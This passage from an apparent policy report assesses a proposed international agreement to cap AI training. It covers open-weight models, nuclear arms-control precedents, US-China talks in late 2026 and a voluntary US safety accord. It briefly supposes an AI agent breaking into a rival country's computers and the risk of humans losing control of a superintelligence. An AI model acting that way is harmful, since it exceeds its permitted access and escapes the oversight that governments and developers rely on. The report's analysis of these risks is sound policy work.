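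### Models that anyone can download

A secret project could build on existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, and no treaty could recall all the copies.

The danger depends on how far these open models lag behind the best private ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish many of their models, so the best open models probably lagged by about as much. If that were still true, governments would have only about six months between the first private model with a dangerous ability and an open model that matched it. After that, an agreement would have to control what people did with a model they already had.

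The MIRI draft limits further training of these models to 10^23 FLOP to prevent people from greatly improving them. But a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, so somebody could break the rule without owning any forbidden hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that officials might have to lower the hardware limit to eight H100s, though this would only double the time needed.

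### What two arms-control treaties suggest

Nuclear weapons treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections and that agreements can last for decades, but they also show how such agreements fail.

| | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To remove a class of American and Soviet missiles | To stop the spread of nuclear weapons |
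| Duration | Signed in 1987; the United States left in 2019 | In force since 1970 |
| Cheating | The United States accused Russia of breaking it | North Korea produced plutonium in secret |
| Withdrawal | Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer comply either | North Korea left and tested a weapon in 2006 |

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors spent 13 years checking places that had made the banned missiles. They could weigh vehicles leaving the sites and sometimes X-ray them. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely, and it worked for a long time. A ban on more intelligent AI systems would be harder to enforce because, unlike the missiles, those systems could become a hundred times easier to build every few years.

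The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, acquired nuclear weapons, and so did North Korea. The world has survived these failures, but a single failure could defeat an agreement on superintelligence. Such an agreement would therefore have to work much better than one of the most successful arms-control treaties.

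States may have less reason to cheat on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one. A government that builds a nuclear weapon controls it afterwards. If leaders believed they would lose control of a superintelligence, a secret project would be as dangerous to them as to anyone else. The agreement would be at risk if even one powerful government stopped believing this, or thought its own scientists had found a way to keep control.

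The MIRI draft would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that year. Scher and colleagues admit that this goes further than past treaties. A small country might comply. But if the United States or China left, it would most likely be to use those chips, and the other members could enforce the rule only by threatening one of the world's strongest powers.

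### The position in December 2026

The United States and China have taken a few early steps. At their September summit, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). One likely use is to warn the other country when an AI agent breaks into its computers. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

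On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the wider dialogue to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

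On the same trip, Trump rejected the idea behind every treaty proposal, telling Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi called for the two countries to work together on security risks and keep AI under human control, but this is much weaker than proposing a limit on its capabilities. The United States had also just tightened its restrictions on selling technology to China. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

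Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations could support. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could approach a full agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel fits the early part of that plan. Advance notice would be a much better sign of progress, because a government would have to reveal something its rival wanted to know.

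The voluntary White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September applies only in the United States. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They are also to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

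The accord sets no maximum for a model's intelligence or training, so a company could comply fully and still build a superintelligence. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people expect of a responsible company, even one that did not sign. The auditors might also provide some of the domestic reporting that an incident channel would need. But auditors hired by American companies would give a Chinese government little proof of American restraint.

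### How long the assurance could last

An agreement like the MIRI draft, if the United States and China adopted it, could probably offer a few years of assurance at a time. If the limits stayed fixed and research was not effectively banned, the computing needed to match a given model would keep falling. Developers could then match a model of the largest permitted size without approval after about four years at the slowest estimated rate, or in under two years if the computing needed fell sixteenfold each year. Lowering the limits every year would help until they were low enough to cover hardware that millions of people own. A research ban that slowed the decline to a factor of 1.3 a year could extend the period to well over a decade, but nobody has shown that a ban could do this.

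Politics might end the agreement sooner. A 3 percent chance of collapse each year would mean about a 26 percent chance of collapse within ten years. The INF Treaty lasted 32 years, which suggests that rivals can sometimes keep an agreement for longer, though its members did not have to keep giving up a technology that was becoming more valuable.

Much of the agreement would need constant renewal. Under the draft, countries would update their chip registers every 90 days and review the whole agreement every three years. Inspectors would need new methods as training changed, and chip makers would have to build new locks into each generation of chips. Each new government in Washington and Beijing would also have to believe the danger was real, even if the agreement had prevented anything alarming from happening.

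Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until researchers have built a track record of solving alignment problems over several years, and think this could take decades. An agreement renewed every few years could last that long, but it could fail at each renewal.

Countries would have more warning that an agreement was failing if its members had fewer chips. The MIRI draft lets members keep their data centres, so a country that abandoned the agreement could start training almost at once. If members had dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give the other members time to respond. But all members would then have to give up most of the AI services people use today.
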